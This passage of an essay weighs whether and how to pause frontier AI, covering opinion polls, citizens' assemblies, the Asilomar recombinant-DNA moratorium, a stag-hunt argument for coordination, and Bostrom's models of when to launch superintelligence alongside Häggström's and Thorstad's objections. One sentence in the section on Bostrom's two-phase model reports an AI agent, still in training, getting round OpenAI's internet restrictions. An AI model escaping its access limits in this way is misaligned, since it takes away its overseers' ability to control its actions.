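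Polls also show little about what people would think after considering the matter. Lawfare's *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* describes them as broad indicators of how the public may judge a proposal. Respondents answer in a few seconds, usually without hearing about the possible downsides of a pause or whether other countries would join it. Some people will also give an opinion on almost anything. When researchers at the University of Cincinnati asked people in the late 1970s about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act", about a third gave an opinion. Views about the speed of AI are surely better founded. But nobody asked the 64 per cent whether they would still want a slowdown if it meant waiting two more years for a cancer drug.

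### What people conclude after discussion

Political scientists have tried to find out what people think after they have had time to learn about a subject. They choose a small group by lottery, so that it resembles the whole population, and give its members evidence, expert witnesses and a chance to argue with one another. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* puts the usual size at 40 to 800 people, who often spend 40 hours or more on the subject and are paid for their time. A group that makes recommendations is generally called a citizens' assembly. In a deliberative poll, the organisers ask members the same questions before and after this process to measure how their opinions change.

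Such groups have discussed AI several times. In 2019 two citizens' juries in England, each with 18 members, spent five days weighing accuracy against explanations in AI systems that can't fully provide both. They preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but gave explanations at least as much weight in recruitment and criminal justice. A yes-or-no poll would probably have missed this sensible distinction.

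AI companies have run larger exercises, which Hélène Landemore describes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, advised OpenAI on one of them. In 2022 Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. In 2023 and 2024 it held two forums on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 participants, on subjects such as how open chatbots should be with their users. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, gathered principles for a model from about 1,000 Americans. They then trained a model on those principles, and in some areas it gave less biased answers than a model trained on Anthropic's own principles.

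These exercises suggest that ordinary people can discuss AI usefully. But none of them was about whether to pause frontier AI, so there is no good evidence of what the public would think of a pause after hearing both sides. Opinion could move either way, because some people would learn that the heads of the AI companies take the danger of extinction seriously, and others would learn how much sick people might lose from a pause.

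The companies also chose the subjects and controlled what happened next. On Landemore's account, they consulted people when it suited them. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude. She complains that a small internal team wrote it with advice from Claude and some outside experts, but none from the tens of millions of people who use Claude. OpenAI had funded ten teams in 2023 to try out ways of gathering public input, but she says that nothing on the scale of the company's reach followed.

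### Reasons to keep the public out

Most people can't judge whether a training run is safe. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes leaving technical diagnosis to experts and asking citizens about values and acceptable risk, much as jurors rely on expert witnesses to explain ballistics. This division is harder to make for frontier AI than for most subjects, because the experts disagree so widely. If they all put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent, citizens could decide whether that was too high. But when one expert says 20 per cent and another says practically zero, citizens have to decide whom to believe, which is partly a technical judgement. Legislators face the same difficulty, and few of them know more about machine learning than the average citizen.

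Katja Grace's essay for the research group AI Impacts, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists objections she had heard to trying to slow the technology, including that it was practically impossible to convince AI professors of the danger, let alone any real fraction of humanity. That objection is weaker now, since most Americans already want AI to slow down. The current worry is about what the public might do, and in November 2026 Grace argued that involving the public is not very dangerous.

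Her claim is most plausible as a comparison. If the public stays out, the decision stays with competing companies and the officials they lobby, rather than passing to disinterested experts. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* points to a stalled bill in London, a slimmed-down AI Act in Brussels and shelved disclosure rules in Washington, and says that only one side has been organised at every stage. Public pressure could still produce something worse, since an angry majority might demand a measure that looked tough but protected nobody. But anyone who wants to keep the public out has to show that those who would decide instead are likely to do better.

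Others fear that AI will become a party issue. Democrats are already more worried than Republicans. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said "too fast", a gap of 22 points. The gap was 27 points in the CBS poll and only 10 in the Fox News poll in January, but the questions differ too much to prove that the parties have moved apart. Hendrix notes that the Washington Post described Democrats as using Trump's resistance to regulation against him in the midterm campaign.

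The parties have not fully split over AI, however. In three of the four polls that gave figures by party, most Republicans also thought AI was moving too fast. Stan (2026) reports in *Hit the brakes* that Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, who agree on very little, both called for stronger oversight at the Pro-Human Assembly in September. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, so neither is yet widely seen as better on the issue. ATotal split would be a poor reason to exclude the public from the decision, since democracies regularly decide questions on which parties disagree. But it would make a pause less stable, because a new government could cancel it before safety researchers had finished their work.

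Mass politics may also produce crude law. Marchers need a demand that fits on a placard, and "Stop AI" leaves open whether a hospital may train a model to read scans. But people who demand a law rarely write it. Americans who wanted cleaner air in 1970 left Congress and a new agency to set the permitted level of sulphur dioxide. Similarly, the public could choose the law's aim and the limit of acceptable danger, and legislators could work out which training runs exceed that limit. Much could go wrong at that stage, but campaigners can reduce the risk by publishing a draft of the law they want, so that critics can find the mistakes before anyone votes on it.

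Security sometimes requires secrecy or speed, but neither is a reason to keep the public from deciding whether to pause. If a model discovers how to break into banks, its developer shouldn't publish the method, but voters could still be told that the model can do it. They have long argued about nuclear weapons without knowing how to build one. If AI agents are attacking a hospital's computers, nobody can wait for a vote. For such emergencies, *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes that an assembly meet in advance to set limits on what officials may do. Another assembly could review afterwards whether the officials acted legitimately. A pause would take months to negotiate, which leaves time to ask people about it.

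### The biologists' moratorium

Scientists have asked for a halt to their own work before, and the public had little part in it. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut genes from one organism and join them to the DNA of another, a technique called recombinant DNA. The bacteria they used were related to those in the human gut, and some researchers worried that a strain carrying genes for antibiotic resistance, or genes from a tumour virus, might escape and infect people. In July 1974 eleven of them, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off the experiments that worried them most until scientists understood the hazards better. As far as anyone knows, their colleagues complied.

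In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what should happen next. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to how dangerous each experiment seemed, but that a few experiments should still wait. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued similar guidelines in 1976.

Scientists often cite Asilomar as a model of responsibility. Senator Edward Kennedy gave the scientists involved credit for thinking about the consequences of their work, but objected that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. He said they were making public policy "in private". The organisers had also kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings off the agenda, which made agreement easier but left out much of what other people might have wanted to discuss.

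No known epidemic came out of the laboratories, and the government later relaxed its rules. This is some evidence that the scientists judged the danger well, but it doesn't address Kennedy's complaint about who had made the judgement.

The public did get a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts. When Harvard planned a laboratory for the more hazardous recombinant DNA research in 1976, the city council held hearings and asked for a delay. It then appointed a review board of residents from outside the field, who spent months questioning scientists on both sides. In January 1977 the board recommended that the research go ahead with safeguards slightly stricter than the federal ones, and the council turned this advice into law.

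The Cambridge residents were not hysterical, they were no longer ignorant by the end, and the law they recommended was not crude. But this is a single case, from a university city where the scientists were neighbours, and the process took about half a year. The city also had a much easier task than anyone trying to control frontier AI, because it could inspect a laboratory inside its own borders and did not need a rival power to agree.

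### A citizens' assembly for the world

Landemore and Tang would like to try something similar on a world scale. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), published eleven days after Amodei's September essay, they propose a citizens' assembly to set the pace of development. Its members would represent the diversity of humanity, and it would be independent of AI companies and national governments. They had already argued for choosing citizens at random in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), written with the researcher Andrew Sorota.

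If a lottery gave every person on Earth the same chance of selection, a body of 1,000 members would have roughly 175 each from India and China and about 40 from the United States. No existing institution gives the people most exposed to decisions made in California so much weight compared with the people who make those decisions. It would also be hard to persuade Congress to accept such a body.

Landemore and Tang think rivals might accept such a body because the race between companies and between states resembles a stag hunt, a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and the others then go hungry. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter will take the hare if he expects someone else to leave.

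Suppose two rivals each gain 10 if both slow down. A rival who keeps racing gains 4 whatever the other does, and one who slows down alone gains nothing. If *p* is the chance that the other will slow down, slowing down gains 10*p* on average, which is better than racing whenever *p* is above 0.4. Each side therefore only needs to be fairly confident that the other will slow down. For this reason, Landemore and Tang want to give the rivals assurance rather than put them under a world government. Assurance requires verification, so that each side can see what the other is doing, and a witness whom all sides believe.

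The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could help with verification, but the companies hire them and set the thresholds they apply. That will not reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. An assembly that answered to neither Washington nor Beijing would be more credible, because its members would own no shares in the companies and would not be seeking reelection.

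The argument depends on the payoffs. If winning the race while the other side slowed down were worth 12 instead of 4, each side would do better by racing even if it trusted the other completely, and no witness could change that. Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins suggests that he sees the payoffs this way. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead is worth little if it might ruin everyone, including the leader. So the assembly could reassure governments that already fear the technology, but it would first have to persuade other governments that the technology is dangerous.

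A lottery assembly also depends on someone with the power to act on its recommendations. In *Democracy without division*, a sceptical review of Landemore's latest book, Rentoul (2026) accepts that such assemblies helped Irish politicians overcome inertia on same-sex marriage and abortion. He writes that Emmanuel Macron used one in France to try to get round opposition to green taxes on petrol, without success. In Ireland, parliament put both questions to referendums and the voters agreed. A world assembly would have no parliament to do this. Tang's example of a successful agreement, the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, was a treaty between governments, and Tang credits its deadline with making companies switch refrigerants.

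Landemore answers in her August essay that the results could carry weight without being law, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. Governments that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or chip supplies. She admits that many signatories violate the declaration daily. The penalties would also work poorly against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

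Time is a further difficulty. Amodei hopes that pacing will gain a year or two in all, and global public deliberation may take longer than that to organize. In 2024, Landemore described plans to launch a permanent global citizens' assembly at a United Nations summit that September. In March 2025, Patel and Wilson's *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* described one as still being set up, with climate as its first subject. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for public deliberation in international AI governance, was still designing community assemblies in September 2026.

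For this reason, Landemore proposed in August starting with a quicker process. AI chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from the technology and what it should never do, and would draft a statement within months. People would then correct the draft in online discussions. National assemblies and a final global one, convened by the United Nations, would replace the draft if there was time. Landemore concedes that chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity. She also cites The Economist's comparison of 25 AI models with surveys from 88 countries, in which some models gave answers that were more secular or individualist than those of any country surveyed. The companies would also have a conflict of interest that no sampling method can remove, because they would be running a consultation on how far to restrain themselves.

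Even a well-run assembly might disappoint the people who campaign for one. In its *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a coalition formed in 2025 to promote such assemblies doubts that AI safety would come up by default in most assemblies outside a few countries. People in poorer countries might reasonably care more about access to AI than about slowing it down. The coalition also imagines a world assembly on the climate in the early 1970s, which might have concluded that air pollution was urgent and that warming could wait. Governments could then have quoted that verdict for decades. An assembly on AI would need to meet again as the evidence changed, and its first verdict should expire unless a later assembly renewed it.

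The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers pay too much attention to random selection and formal debate, and too little to the lasting publics that shape how people act together. A randomly selected jury disbands when its work is done, so it can't respond if a government later breaks its promise, as a union, a church or a protest movement could. If that is right, an assembly could tell governments what people think of a pause after hearing the evidence, but organised campaigners would have to make governments act on those views.

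## Weighing a pause by the lives of people now alive

Whoever decides on a pause, whether a parliament or a citizens' assembly, will have to ask what people alive today would lose from the delay. The most detailed attempt at an answer is a February 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He concluded that people now alive should usually want superintelligence fairly soon, even at a risk of extinction that most of them would find appalling. This shocked some of his admirers, because he did much to start the study of existential risk.

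Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, judging an act by how it affects people who exist or will exist regardless of what we do. He leaves the impersonal view, which counts the lives of all possible future people, for later work. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether digital minds have moral status and whether we live in a simulation.

### An operation that may kill the patient

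Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease, who can expect to live for several more months without a bypass, or for many years with one if he survives the operation. He draws the comparison because about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, from disease, ageing and other causes. Bostrom responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by saying that everyone also dies if nobody builds it.

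His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). If the launch went well, Bostrom supposes, new medicine could hold everyone's annual risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, or about 0.07 per cent. At that rate people would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everybody. Launching then gives the average person (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years and never launching gives her 40, so launching is better if

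(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97.

On these assumptions, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk of annihilation is below 97 per cent. The threshold is this high because superintelligence is assumed to give people 1,400 years of life. If it gave them only 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. It would rise to 67 per cent if those 60 years were twice as good as life is now.

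Bostrom also posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, where a reader pointed to a footnote saying that *x* can stand instead for the share of humanity that a launch would kill. The formula therefore gives a 97 per cent risk of killing everyone the same score as a deal that would certainly kill 97 per cent of people and let the other 3 per cent live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept that deal. Bostrom replied that he had never meant to call a 97 per cent risk acceptable, only to show that life expectancy goes up. He added that people might have other reasons to reject the deal, since it involves actively killing people and leaves the survivors far better off than the victims. The reply is fair, but it is also a concession that a gamble can raise everyone's life expectancy and still be wrong to take.

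### How long to wait

Safety research may make a later launch less dangerous, so the options include launching later as well as now or never. Similarly, a patient can put off an operation until surgeons get better at it, but he may die waiting.

The reasoning is easiest to follow in a simplified version of Bostrom's model. It ignores the years people live before the launch, which are few compared with 1,400, and looks for the launch date that gives a person the best chance of living to see a successful launch. Let *m* be her annual risk of dying from ordinary causes. If she has 40 years left on average, *m* is 1/40, or 0.025. Let *p* be the risk that a launch would kill everyone. It starts at 50 per cent, and safety research reduces it at a rate *k* of 10 per cent a year. If the launch takes place after *t* years, her chance of being alive and surviving it is

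e<sup>−*mt*</sup> × (1 − 0.5e<sup>−*kt*</sup>).

Another year of waiting reduces the risk of catastrophe by about *kp*. It costs her about *m*(1 − *p*), which is the chance that she dies that year when a launch would have succeeded. At the start the gain is 10 per cent of 50 per cent, or 5 percentage points, and the cost is 2.5 per cent of 50 per cent, or 1.25 points, so she should wait. The gain shrinks as the risk falls, and it equals the cost when

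*p* = *m*/(*k* + *m*) = 0.025/0.125 = 20 per cent.

The risk takes about nine years to fall from 50 to 20 per cent. Waiting that long raises her chance of living to see a successful launch from 50 to 64 per cent. Bostrom's own model, which includes the years before the launch, gives a wait of 9.4 years.

The best wait depends on *k* in a surprising way.

| Rate of safety progress (*k*) | Risk at which to launch | Best wait, if the risk starts at 50% |
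|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 71% | None |
| 5% a year | 33% | 8.1 years |
| 10% a year | 20% | 9.2 years |
| 20% a year | 11% | 7.5 years |
| 50% a year | 5% | 4.7 years |

The optimal wait is longest when safety research moves at an intermediate speed. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough to get most of its benefit. If it is very slow, a year's wait reduces the risk by only half a percentage point, less than the 1.25 points she loses by waiting, so she does better not to wait.

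A campaigner who believes that safety research is making no progress therefore can't use this model to argue for a temporary pause. She would have to argue that nobody should ever build superintelligence, and on Bostrom's simplest assumptions that is right only if the risk is above 97 per cent. Häggström is appalled that an immediate launch can be the best choice in the model at a risk of 95 per cent. The model gives this result when safety research makes no progress.

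Nobody has measured *k*, and a pause might change it. Progress could slow if researchers had no new systems to study, or speed up if the companies moved staff from building models to making them safe. The starting risk, which Amodei has put at 10 to 25 per cent, matters as much. With *k* at 10 per cent, that range gives waits from nothing to about two years. He hopes to gain about the same from pacing.

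### Counting the deaths

The annual death rate of 2.5 per cent is much too high for the near future. It would mean 200 million deaths next year among the world's eight billion people, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies 62 million, or just under 0.8 per cent. The rates differ because he assumes a constant death rate, whereas most people now alive are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now.

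This error makes waiting look more harmful than it is. With *m* at 0.8 per cent, the risk threshold for launching falls from 20 per cent to about 7 per cent, and the best wait rises from nine years to about nineteen. Nineteen years is somewhat too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. Even so, if the risk started at 20 per cent, replacing the higher death rate with a realistic one would change the simplified model's result from launching at once to waiting eight or nine years.

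The daily death toll also gives a rough test for a short pause. Suppose superintelligence would end almost all deaths, and a one-year pause would delay this by exactly a year. The pause would then lead to up to 62 million deaths, or 0.8 per cent of humanity, so it would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent only half of all deaths, a reduction of 0.4 points would be enough. The death toll is therefore a powerful argument against a pause that does nothing for safety, but a weak one if the pause would cut the risk by several points.

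### Impatience, caution and the worst off

Bostrom refines his model by adding one consideration at a time. The table shows how long it is best to wait at four starting levels of risk if safety research reduces the risk by 10 per cent a year.

| What the model includes | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
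| Also a discount of 3% a year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also a life twice as good after launch | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also aversion to risk | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

A discount rate of 3 per cent means that a year of life counts for about 3 per cent less for each year it lies in the future. At that rate, 1,400 years are worth about 33 years, and the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice the one they already expect, and the highest risk at which launching immediately is better than never launching falls from 97 to 44 per cent. For this reason, discounting usually favours a later launch. It can favour an earlier one if life afterwards would be far better, because an impatient person dislikes waiting for the improvement.

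Risk aversion also lengthens the wait. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately, although their expected number of remaining years would be the same. Bostrom accounts for this by valuing each additional year slightly less than the one before, using a typical estimate from health economics. At a starting risk of 50 per cent, this adds nearly two years to the wait.

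The old and the young have conflicting interests that these averages don't show. In the simplified model, with a risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls at 10 per cent a year, an eighty-year-old in a rich country would want to wait only about two years, while a healthy thirty-year-old would want to wait more than twenty. Poor and unhappy people also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

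Bostrom argues that prioritarians, who hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, would therefore choose an earlier date than the averages suggest. He finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left to live than people in rich countries, even though they are younger on average. His argument depends on identifying the worst off by how they would fare without superintelligence. If a launch failed, the worst off would be the children it killed, and a prioritarian who gave them priority would want to wait.

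Someone might also think that about seventy years make a full life and that further years add little. The old would then have little to gain from a launch and the young could lose most of a normal life, so the best wait would be much longer. Bostrom replies that people think poorly of extreme old age because of the illness and loneliness that now come with it, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of their remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but much weaker evidence that a person's nine-hundredth year would be worth as much to her as her thirtieth.

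### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom's most elaborate models divide the time before launch into two phases. In the first, developers are still working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he does not define precisely. The second begins when they have a system they could deploy and lasts for as long as they hold it back. Safety research should go fastest at the start of the second phase, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it to help them. Bostrom assumes that they would reduce the risk at an annual rate of 70 per cent for about four months, 25 per cent for the following year, then 5 per cent and eventually 2 per cent.

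In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and safety research reduces the risk by 5 per cent a year until then. Developers should hold the finished system back for about nine months if a launch today would carry a 20 per cent risk, and for 1.3 years if it would carry a 50 per cent risk. When Bostrom also lets people choose how fast to reach AGI, the best course in both cases is to skip the five years if possible and then wait 1.3 years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

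Campaigners want to stop before the dangerous system exists, while Bostrom would build it and then pause before launching it. His conclusion depends heavily on the burst of progress he assumes, and the rates are guesses. He also assumes that only the launch can cause a catastrophe. But the agent that got round OpenAI's internet restrictions in September 2026 was still in training, so a system can reach the outside world before anyone decides to deploy it. If a more capable system could do serious harm in that way, the wait before launch would not be safe either. A wait of more than a year would also probably require an agreement among developers, because Bostrom thinks the leader is only a few months ahead of its rivals.

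Bostrom's last model adds safety tests, which a dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. In one scenario the tests increase the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In others they shorten the wait. Bostrom points out that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. His argument for testing is close to the case for a conditional pause, and a campaigner could accept it without sharing his enthusiasm for getting to AGI quickly.

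### The evidence for the cures

All these results depend on what superintelligence would do for medicine. In the best-known forecast, the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that powerful AI, once it existed, could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, enough to cure or prevent most major diseases. Häggström, who is otherwise very critical of Amodei, calls the essay inspired. But the forecast depends on AI systems that do not yet exist.

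AI has already helped to produce promising drugs. In September 2026 the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had given the first patient a dose in what it called the world's first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The drug, rentosertib, treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), the company plans to recruit 320 patients at 47 centres in China, give them either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and compare how fast the two groups lose lung capacity. The trial is meant to test the drug's benefit in more patients, and over a longer time, than an earlier trial did.

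The company therefore needs at least a year to test one drug for one disease, and longer if it recruits the patients gradually, whereas Amodei's forecast covers most diseases within a decade. Even an AI that could design a drug in an afternoon would have to wait a year to observe a year of lung decline. Amodei answers that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients and a lot of time to detect any effect. He is partly right. About 2 per cent of seventy-year-olds in a rich country die within a year. Suppose a treatment gave them the death rate of twenty-year-olds, and researchers gave it to 1,000 of them and a placebo to another 1,000. After a year they would expect about twenty deaths in the placebo group and one or none in the other. That year would be enough to show that the treatment worked, although ruling out late side effects might take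 many more.

Bostrom treats this delay inconsistently. He doubts that AI just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass trials and then spread around the world. Yet in his model the death rate falls as soon as a launch succeeds. If cures always took ten years to reach people after a launch, correcting this mistake would not change the best launch date in the simplified model, because everyone's chance of living to receive them would fall by the same proportion whatever the date. Slow trials are a good argument for a pause only if trials, rather than a shortage of good ideas, limit medical progress. If laboratories already have more promising drugs than hospitals can test, a one-year pause would delay cures by less than a year.

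The size of the benefit matters much more. If superintelligence would give people 1,400 years, Bostrom's full formula gives a wait of about nine years for a risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls at 10 per cent a year. With a benefit of 60 years, the wait is twenty years, and the risk at launch would be below 7 per cent. Bostrom said on LessWrong that he had chosen 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate how life expectancy could rise even at a high risk. No treatment has ever given old people the death rate of the young, so anyone who relies on that number is assuming an unprecedented success. It may happen, but a forecast of twenty more years has much better support.

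Bostrom also assumes that everyone would get the longer life. Another LessWrong reader asked what would happen if only billionaires received it, in which case the average person would gain almost nothing. Bostrom leaves most such questions aside. Other readers objected that a failed launch might be worse than death, for example if a few people used AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's model has no outcome worse than dying. He points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave some people alive, but he counts that only as a reason to tolerate more risk.

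### What would continue during a pause

A pause would not interrupt the rentosertib trial. Doctors and scientists would probably find new uses for the models they already had, and under PauseAI's proposal work on specialised medical AI would continue. The loss from a pause is therefore the additional benefit that more capable general models would have brought. Nobody has a good estimate of how much of AI's medical promise depends on them.

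Medical progress during a pause would also lower the risk of dying while waiting. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that cuts age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, without AGI. People could then wait fifty years for a safer launch with a smaller risk of dying than they would face over ten years today. In another of his scenarios, AGI is already available and carries a 50 per cent risk. The best wait is 1.3 years at today's death rate, but 6.3 years if ordinary medicine has already lowered the death rate to that of a twenty-year-old.

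A LessWrong reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, even though he admits it could postpone the best launch date considerably. Bostrom replied without giving an estimate. He said that research on ageing had been slow so far but that AI might speed it up before superintelligence arrived, which he saw as one more reason to start any pause as late as possible. He is right that pausing now may leave medicine with less useful general models than pausing later would, but the later models would also be more dangerous.

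### Häggström's objections

Besides the lack of consent, Häggström's main complaints are that Bostrom ignores most of what people want, that the paper leaves out future generations, and that politicians might take it literally.

The model counts how long people live and how good their lives are, but people care about other things too. A grandmother might turn down a gamble that would benefit her, because she wants her grandchildren to grow up. Bostrom discusses this case and thinks such wishes roughly cancel out, since younger people also want their parents and grandparents to live long enough to benefit. This is plausible for wishes about particular relatives, but it does not cover someone who wants her language, her religion or humanity itself to survive, because nobody has an opposite wish to balance hers. Häggström considers the possible reply that people are confused about their own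 interests, and calls it paternalism. Bostrom gave a milder answer to a similar complaint on LessWrong, saying that a patient makes the final decision about his operation, but an analysis of the risks can still help him make it.

Häggström says the thought of policymakers reading Bostrom's paper gives him nightmares. Bostrom writes in it that his analysis alone does not support any particular policy, partly because real pauses could go wrong in ways the model leaves out. Häggström regards such disclaimers as a way to avoid blame and accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which a writer lets readers take away a bold claim, then retreats to a modest one when somebody objects. When a LessWrong reader predicted that people would quote the paper in this way, Bostrom conceded this was plausible and said he had no particular talent for staying on message.

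The paper's wording gives Häggström some support. In the version on his website, Bostrom writes that it "becomes clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. The LessWrong version says only that this is "plausible", and his models support no stronger claim. And a motto such as "swift to harbor, slow to berth" is advice, even with a disclaimer beside it. A politician or lobbyist who quotes the 97 per cent threshold without the assumptions behind it misleads people, and so does a campaigner who says that Bostrom would accept a 97 per cent chance of extinction.

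Häggström also finds it strange that Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make philosophers think about the far future, considers only people now alive. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and postponing the other. Bostrom told LessWrong readers that he does not endorse the person-affecting view, all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more complicated truth, and that working out what each part implies is worthwhile. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but his results can settle when superintelligence should arrive only if future people count for nothing.

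A LessWrong reader reran the model with people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. With a risk of extinction at launch that starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the wait rose from eight months to eleven years. Each person's life expectancy fell from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk fell from about 19 per cent to about 6 per cent.

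## Future generations, economic growth and very small probabilities

A person who would give up a tenth of her life expectancy for later generations still puts herself well ahead of them. On the impersonal view, by contrast, a life in the distant future counts as much as one today. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people could live in just the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, it would hold 10<sup>23</sup> people at a time. If they lived for about a century each, every century of delay in settling those stars would mean 10<sup>23</sup> fewer lives, or more than ten trillion for every second. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10<sup>29</sup> lives a second.

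Bostrom argued that utilitarians, who want to maximize total wellbeing, should make reducing existential risk their first, second, third and fourth priorities, even though their view might seem to favor faster technological progress above all else. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. If a settled universe would flourish for a billion years, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of its value, whereas extinction would lose all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of ten million years, which is one percent of the billion years.

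By this arithmetic, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than one in a billion. For people now alive, the threshold was about 0.8 percentage points, eight million times as high. But if a pause gave less careful developers the lead and raised the risk by one percentage point, it would do as much harm as a ten-million-year delay. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's argument can largely ignore the harm from waiting, but still has to find out whether a pause would make extinction less likely.

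She also has to give distant lives their full weight. If she discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, a one-year delay loses about 1 per cent of its value, as much as one percentage point of extinction risk would. To be worthwhile, a one-year pause would then have to reduce that risk by about one point, close to the figure for living people. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, favours a small discount because forecasts get worse the further ahead we look. That is a good reason to be unsure how a pause would affect people a million years from now, but not to care less about them if they exist.

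### How long humanity would last

Bostrom's figure of ten million years also depends on humanity surviving for a very long time after getting past AI. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that this assumption fits badly with the pessimism of many people who worry about extinction. In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. People who survive the present century can then expect 1/*r* centuries in all, counting this one. If *r* is 20 per cent, that is five centuries, so cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth a hundredth of that, or five years of human existence. If *r* were 2 per cent, the same cut would be worth fifty years. In a more dangerous world, people who escape one catastrophe will probably soon meet another, so escaping the first is worth less.

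Assuming that life will improve doesn't help the pessimist much. Suppose the value of each century grows so fast that the hundredth century from now is worth ten thousand times as much as this one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 50,000 present centuries if the risk per century, *r*, is 0.2 per cent, but only 4.5 if it is 20 per cent.

Thorstad thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the danger is temporary, which he calls the time of perils hypothesis. If the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in each later one, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth ten centuries. For the same cut to be worth ten million years again, the risk in later centuries would have to fall to about one in ten million per century. Thorstad considers the hypothesis poorly supported.

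*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years. This is a good but incomplete answer. Someone who gives only 1 per cent credence to a safe future of a billion years can still value a one-point cut in extinction risk at 100,000 years, a hundredth of ten million. But nearly all of that value comes from the most optimistic scenario she considers, and she has little evidence of how likely that scenario is.

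The hypothesis is also awkward for people who want a permanent ban. One common reason for expecting later centuries to be safer is that a well-behaved superintelligence would protect people from other dangers. Anyone who relies on that reason should want superintelligence to be built eventually, after a pause.

None of this makes a short pause a bad idea. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would still save 80 million people now alive, in expectation. Thorstad's argument only removes the enormous multiplier that would make those 80 million seem unimportant.

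### Successors

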